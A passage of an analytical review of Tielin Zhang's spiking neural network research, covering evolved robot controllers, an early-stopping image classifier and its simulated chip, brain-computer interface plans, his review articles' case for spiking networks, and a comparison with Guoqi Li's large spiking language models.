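These figures are calculated from the number of operations and a standard amount of energy for each, so they leave out the robot and the simulator. This matters most for running, where a real robot taking 20 steps a second would need more than ten days to collect 18.3 million steps, compared with about 14 hours for PPO's million. The calculation also doesn't account for evolution's removal of some connections, so it may understate the saving on hardware that can skip them.

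The result about connections is more convincing. When Duzhen Zhang and colleagues used the same genetic algorithm to change the weights instead, the networks never matched PPO at running or swimming, although they did about as well as the original method at standing up. The team also tried choosing the connections with PPO, and performance got worse during training. They take this as a sign that their spiking network needs a genetic algorithm. That may be true of this design, but it isn't a general rule, since they also cite other groups that trained spiking controllers with PPO.

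The speech work uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and gives its spiking units more complex dynamics in order to recognise speech efficiently. The paper appeared at AAAI in 2023 with Qingyu Wang as first author, and Zhang presented the work in a talk listed by Underline.

### A network that decides when to stop

A spiking network uses time and energy at every time step, but many images are easy enough to recognise after one or two. *Adaptive Timestep Improved Spiking Neural Network for Efficient Image Classification* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presents a network that stops as soon as its confidence in a classification is high enough.

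After each step, the network converts the potentials of its output units into a probability for each class. If the highest probability is above a threshold, the network outputs that class. Otherwise it runs another step, up to a fixed maximum. The output units never fire or reset, so their potentials carry over to the next step. With the default settings, the threshold is 99.9% on the first step, 99.8% on the second and 99.7% on the third. An image that reached 97% for "cat" on the first step and 99.85% on the second would be classified as a cat after two steps.

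Early stopping is useful only if the early answers are accurate, and in an ordinary spiking network they often aren't. One network design, trained in the usual way, classified only 34.43% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after one step. Li and colleagues changed the training so that mistakes on early steps counted more, and modified the output layer. One-step accuracy rose to 86.93%, and nearly all of the gain came from the new training.

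With a maximum of four steps, the network used an average of 2.00 to 2.19 steps on CIFAR-10 and about 2.5 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. On images from a camera that outputs pulses, it used 4.13 or 5.57 of a possible ten steps, depending on the design. Its accuracy was never more than half a point below that of the fixed-step networks, and on CIFAR-100 it was more than three points higher.

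The team reports that the delay before an answer fell by 36.7% to 58.7%. These figures match the drop in the average number of steps, for example from 10 to 4.13, so they hold only if every step takes the same time. An earlier method from 2023 also stops early. It usually needed more steps, but it was more accurate on the pulse-camera images, by 0.3 points with one design and one point with the other.

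Li and colleagues also designed a chip for the network, with a grid of 256 small processors. One processor determines when to stop. The other 255 avoid multiplication, which uses a lot of energy. Because each pulse is either 0 or 1, they can add up the weights of the inputs that fired, and they compute the leak with additions and shifts of binary digits. In a simulation, four of these chips working together used 4.43% to 7.88% as much energy as an RTX 3090 Ti, a powerful graphics card. One of the CIFAR-10 tests took 537.6 joules on the simulated chips and 6,814 on the card, at similar speeds.

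A simulator estimated the energy use from a model of the chip's parts, so it is unclear whether a manufactured chip would run at the assumed 500 MHz, or how much energy it would lose through leakage or use to move data to and from outside memory. The graphics card is also a fairly weak baseline, because it performs full multiplications even when a value is only 0 or 1. Comparison with a chip built to run conventional networks with low-precision numbers would be a harder test and more relevant to small devices.

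Zhang was the third of four authors. The corresponding author was Chen Liang of CASIA, who specialises in computer architecture and circuit design, so Chen probably contributed more to the chip than Zhang did. The author notes in Li and colleagues help to settle Zhang's rank in Shanghai. They list him as a CEBSIT researcher (研究员), the academy's equivalent of a full professor.

### Brain-computer interfaces in Shanghai

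Almost all the details of Zhang's work on brain-computer interfaces come from his University of Chinese Academy of Sciences profile. He writes that he took on the spiking-network algorithms for high-throughput interfaces, which record from many channels at once, in a major city-funded project. He thinks spiking networks suit implants because nerve cells already communicate in pulses. The same kind of network could recognise the brain's signals and help regulate them.

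In 2022 he and four co-authors, including Xiang Cheng and Bo Xu, published a method for spike detection, an early step in this process that picks out the pulses of nerve cells from a noisy electrode recording. According to the title, the method uses a conventional network to improve a simple voltage threshold. The work is relevant to implants, but it doesn't test his idea about spiking networks.

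The profile also mentions a brain-inspired chip designed for implanted brain interfaces. Zhang presents it as a result of his group's algorithms but gives no name, specifications or test results. Elsewhere on the page, he says he helped develop software for a new spiking-network chip system. If this is the same chip, at least part of his own work on it was software. The accelerator in the 2024 paper seems to be a separate project, because it was tested only on images.

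Another team at CEBSIT has an implant in clinical trials. Jiang Qingling (2026), in an article for *China Science Daily*, credits the work to Zhao Zhengtuo, a researcher at the centre who is also affiliated with the company StairMed. By September 2026, more than 40 people had tried the team's system, WRS01. One participant, paralysed by a high spinal injury, uses it to confirm online orders with customers. The article doesn't mention Zhang or say whether the system uses a spiking network.

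## The case for spiking networks in his review articles

Zhang's plans for brain implants follow from an argument in his review articles. He thinks researchers should look for tasks that suit spiking networks instead of making them compete on tasks designed for conventional ones. He considers reading and influencing the pulses of a living brain the most promising task, because spiking networks save energy, handle timing well and resemble the brain, and because brain signals already come as pulses.

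### The reviews and their authors

Zhang wrote the first review with Bo Xu. It appeared in the *Chinese Journal of Computers* in September 2021, according to Zhang's University of Chinese Academy of Sciences profile. A later review cites it for the view that spiking and conventional networks differ mainly in the operations their units perform and in how they learn.

The second review, *Research Advances and New Paradigms for Biology-inspired Spiking Neural Networks*, came out in Chinese in August 2023. Its Chinese title is more specific and mentions an analysis of the tasks that suit these networks. Zhang is the first and corresponding author. The author notes list five others, including Chengyu Li, who studies the brain circuits of working memory, and Yu Lei, who works on brain-inspired imaging. These two specialities probably influenced the choice of tasks, since the article covers event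 cameras and recordings from laboratory animals.

*Paradigm Survey of Biology-inspired Spiking Neural Networks* (Zheng, Han and Zhang, 2024) makes the same case in English. Its abstract and most of its figures correspond to those of the 2023 article, so it looks like a reworked translation and adds little independent support. Zhang is again the corresponding author and lists the Shanghai centre ahead of CASIA.

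The authorship of one survey, *Recent Advances and New Frontiers in Spiking Neural Networks*, is less clear. The paper and its conference version name only Duzhen Zhang, Jia and Wang (2022), but an online index of machine-learning papers adds Tielin Zhang and Bo Xu. Tielin Zhang's profile does not list the survey. The three named authors are all junior co-authors of his and discuss several of his papers, so the survey is a fair guide to opinion in his group, but it can't be treated as his own words.

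The 2022 survey describes brain-inspired intelligence as "aiming at artificial general intelligence", but there are no known public statements by Tielin Zhang himself on general intelligence, AI safety or governance.

### Energy, timing and biology

The energy premise rests largely on analogy. Zheng and colleagues ask why evolution favoured spiking networks over conventional ones, and treat energy efficiency as the obvious part of the answer. But conventional networks were never an evolutionary alternative. Nerve cells have to send signals along thin, leaky fibres, and an all-or-nothing pulse can travel a long way without fading. That may be enough to explain why brains use pulses, and chips don't have the same problem.

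Other supporters of brain-inspired computing use a similar analogy. In an interview for *Science and Technology Daily*, Dai Xiaopei (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Zhang Xu as saying that the brain runs 86 billion neurons on 20 watts while an AI system of the same scale needs 8 megawatts, a ratio of 400,000 to one. "The same scale" is hard to interpret because a nerve cell has no exact counterpart in a conventional network. Brains also differ from computers in their materials, their speed and where they store memories, so the ratio can't show how much of the saving comes from pulses.

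The quantitative evidence that spiking networks save energy is mixed, and it comes mostly from operation counts and simulated chips. Qianpeng Li and colleagues, including Tielin Zhang, wrote in 2024 that most existing spiking networks run over many synchronised time steps, which increases delay and energy use and makes them less suitable for small devices. They designed a chip to try to fix this. So even in Zhang's own work, pulses alone don't guarantee low energy use, and engineers have to design for it.

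Zheng and colleagues use a small calculation to show the effect of timing. A conventional filter that adds up a two-by-two patch of an image with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 6. A spiking filter receives the values as pulses over five time steps, and its output could be 5, 2 or another number, depending on when the pulses arrive. In a simplified version, each value becomes that number of pulses, and the unit fires once on any step when at least one pulse arrives. It fires three times if the pulses overlap as much as possible, and five times if they cover all five steps.

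This shows that a spiking unit can respond to timing, but whether that helps depends on the input. In a still image, nothing determines when the pulses should arrive, so the extra freedom only adds arbitrary variation. In speech or movement, the timing may carry information, but conventional networks with some form of memory can use it too. The calculation therefore doesn't show that spiking networks use it better.

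Biological plausibility has the firmest experimental support, at least as a claim about brains. Experiments on living cells show that connections change with the timing of pulses and that some changes spread backward. Zheng and colleagues add that in biology this backward spread reaches no further than two layers, so they regard self-backpropagation as more realistic than the standard method. They also claim that a network built on many local rules of this kind will be more adaptable and use less energy, though they concede that it may be worse at individual classification tasks. Their claim about these advantages is an inference from brains to machines, and the experiments on cells can't settle it.

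The spiking networks that researchers use are also only loosely biological. Their usual unit, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, goes back to a model from 1907. Duzhen Zhang, Jia and Wang say that it lacks biological credibility, but that the much more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952, based on recordings from squid nerve fibres, takes too much computation for large networks. A spiking network therefore copies only a few features of a nerve cell, and nobody knows yet whether they are the ones that matter for intelligence.

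### Choosing tasks for spiking networks

In 2022, Duzhen Zhang, Jia and Wang acknowledged that spiking networks usually do worse than conventional ones on still-image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR, but they thought it unwise to judge spiking networks by accuracy alone on such datasets. The burst-spiking network of 2026 is an exception to the usual result on CIFAR-10.

Zheng and colleagues explain that much research treats a spiking network as a conventional network with pulses added, and keeps the same structure and training methods. In the extreme case, researchers convert a trained conventional network directly into a spiking one. The converted network is unlikely to do more than match the original while using less energy, and a still image gives it no timing to exploit. The 2023 article therefore discusses which tasks suit spiking networks and lists three that seem promising: tracking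 moving objects, recognising speech, and continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints.

For vision, spiking networks pair naturally with event cameras, in which each pixel sends a pulse only when the light changes. These cameras react very quickly and avoid much of the blur of ordinary cameras. Zheng and colleagues describe a system that splits the incoming light between two cameras. An event camera with a spiking network finds a moving object, and an ordinary camera with a conventional network identifies it. The design imitates the brain's separate pathways for locating and identifying objects. Zhang's case is thus for using spiking networks alongside conventional ones rather than in place of them, since he leaves detailed recognition to the conventional networks.

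The datasets for testing this idea are weak. Duzhen Zhang, Jia and Wang point out that researchers make the most common ones by showing still images to an event camera. The recorded pulses contain little real information about time. Genuine recordings exist, such as the hand gestures in DvsGesture, but research groups prepare them in different ways, which makes the results hard to compare. A high score on either kind is therefore limited evidence that spiking networks are good at timing.

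Continuous control may be a good use for spiking networks, but the reasons Zheng and colleagues give don't establish it. They say that MuJoCo, a simulator for robot bodies, suits spiking networks because the movements are continuous. They think Atari games suit conventional networks better because the player picks from a few separate actions, and because training often draws random samples from stored experience. But TD3, one of the methods they recommend for training a spiking robot controller, also learns from random samples of stored experience. And in the genetic-algorithm study that Tielin Zhang co-wrote, the sensor readings stayed the same over the four steps before each action, so the timing of the pulses came from the network, not from the robot's movement.

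In all these tasks, pictures and sounds have to be converted into pulses before a spiking network can use them, and the conversion loses information. Event cameras do the conversion in hardware but still lose information. Brain recordings are meant to avoid this problem because the brain's signals are already pulses. The 2023 article describes these pulses as a second world that mirrors the physical one and is about as complex, and it proposes recognising and controlling them as they occur.

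Zheng and colleagues describe two animal experiments that could serve as tests:

- A mouse smells one odour for a second, waits three or six seconds, and smells another for a second. If the two belong together, it should lick for water. A decoder has to work out from the pulses what the mouse is holding in memory during the wait.
- A macaque plays a version of whack-a-mole on a touchscreen. The targets appear at random and may move, and the monkey's hand is free. Electrodes record from areas that plan and control movement, and the decoder's output can be checked against the real path of the hand.

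The second task is harder than the usual laboratory task, in which a monkey makes simple, constrained movements that a linear decoder can often follow. It would be a good test of whether a spiking decoder has an advantage, but so far it is only a proposal. Zheng and colleagues give no accuracy for a spiking decoder on either task and no comparison with a conventional decoder.

The fit between the two kinds of pulse is also less direct than it sounds. Software first has to filter a noisy electrode recording, keeping frequencies from about 300 to 3,000 hertz in the procedure Zheng and colleagues describe, and then detect and sort the pulses. Errors at this stage lose information too. However, the software is recovering pulses that really occurred, whereas the encoding method creates artificial pulses from a photograph. This is a real advantage of brain data, but a conventional network can also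 read the recovered pulses. The premise becomes more persuasive for devices that also stimulate the brain, for example to control epilepsy, because the timing of the output would matter as much as that of the input.

### Progress without spikes

The most serious problem for the wider case is that conventional networks have done so well without pulses. Today's leading language models are conventional networks trained by backpropagation. If biological realism were necessary for rapid progress, they should have stalled by now. Zhang Xu told *Science and Technology Daily* in September 2026 that mainstream AI had reached a bottleneck, partly because of its high energy use and cost.

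The same month, however, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The simulated chip from the 2024 paper was about 13 to 23 times more energy-efficient than a graphics card. At Epoch AI's rate, the cost of conventional AI falls by that factor in 12 to 15 months.

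The comparison is rough, because electricity is only part of the cost of running a model and the chip result concerns small image classifiers. Total energy use could also rise while the cost per answer falls, if people ask for many more answers. But the cost per answer is falling so fast that a one-time 20-fold saving would soon disappear unless spiking networks could adopt each improvement in conventional ones. Methods that stay close to conventional training are better placed to do this than Zhang's own learning rules, which deliberately depart from it.

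His narrower case holds up fairly well against this objection. An implant has strict limits on power and heat, which cheap computing in a distant data centre does not relax. It may also need to respond within milliseconds. For such devices, spiking networks should be compared with a small conventional network on an efficient chip, and the reviews don't make that comparison.

### Guoqi Li's large spiking models

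Spiking networks can also be large, which is another reply to the objection. The best example at CASIA comes from a separate group under Guoqi Li. Zhao Guangli (2026) describes the group's two open-source models, Shunxi (瞬悉) 1.0 and 2.0, in *China Science Daily*. The group trained models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 512 Chinese-made accelerator chips. Zhang's main experiments on learning rules used networks with only a few layers.

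In 2023, Li noticed that a language model processes its training text in parallel but writes its answers one piece at a time, while a brain keeps updating its memory and lets old details fade. This led his group to try to make the model's basic units behave more like the brain by giving them richer internal dynamics.

| Model | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Shunxi 1.0 | First word of an answer more than 100 times sooner, for an input of 4 million tokens (words or parts of words) |
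| Shunxi 1.0 | Text generation 4 to 15 times faster on a phone |
| Shunxi 2.0 | Training cost cut to a tenth, with performance comparable to strong existing models |
| Shunxi 2.0 | First word more than 10 times sooner at 4 million tokens, with less than 0.7% loss of accuracy |

These are substantial gains, but pulses may not be the main cause. A standard language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the input roughly quadruples that part of the work. In a model that keeps a running memory of fixed size, the work only doubles. This difference would produce the largest gains on extremely long inputs, which is where Zhao reports them. A model without pulses could use the same kind of memory, so to separate the two effects, the group would need to compare Shunxi with a non-spiking model that has the same memory design. Zhao also gives no energy measurements and doesn't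 name the models used for comparison.

Li's work supports the general case for brain-inspired AI more than it supports Zhang's version. Li changes the units and memory of a large language model, while Zhang, in his best-known papers, changes the learning rule. Li's team also spent much of its effort adapting large-scale training software to Chinese chips. Shunxi's success is therefore not evidence that reward propagation or self-backpropagation would work at 7 billion parameters. Li told Zhao that even his own approach is still far from fully working.
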